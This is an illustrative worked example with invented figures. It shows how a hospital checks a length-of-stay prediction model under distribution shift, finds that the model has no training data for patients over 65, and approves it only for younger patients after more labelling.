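The following report uses invented numbers. A hospital wants to adopt a weighted model that predicts length of stay in days. The age groups are those of the earlier example with a gap. The training hospital holds out 1,000 patients, none of them over 65, while a fifth of the receiving hospital's patients are over 65. The receiving hospital supplies the inputs of 500 patients and the outcomes of a further 300 chosen at random. These 300 were not used to train or choose the model. A failure is a prediction wrong by more than 10 days. The receiving hospital sets the limits before looking at the outcomes.

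| Measurement | Limit | All patients | Patients up to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, labelled target sample | 2.0 days | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Worst age group, labelled target sample | 3.0 days | 4.6 (over 65) | 1.9 (40 to 65) |
| Failure rate, 95% upper limit | 1% | 5.2% (9 of 300) | 1.2% (0 of 240) |
| Average error, weighted source data | 2.0 days | not available | 1.5 |
| Average error elsewhere (unweighted source data) | 1.5 days | 1.3 | 1.3 |
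| Effective sample size of the held-out data | at least 200 | not available | 360 |
| Target inputs without nearby training data | 1% | 20% | 0% |

The last row rules out using the model for everyone, because its training data included no patients over 65. The hospital could have found this gap from the 500 unlabelled inputs alone. In the labelled sample, all nine failures were for patients over 65, which shows how much the gap matters. An analyst who relied only on weighted cross-validation would have reported an average error of 1.5 days and might have approved the model for everyone.

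For patients up to 65, the difference between the weighted estimate of 1.5 days and the measured 1.6 could be due to chance if individual errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5 days. The model meets every requirement except the one for failure rate, which it misses only because 240 cases are too few to show a rate below 1%. The hospital should label another 60 patients in this age range and approve the model for this group only if it finds no failures. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.
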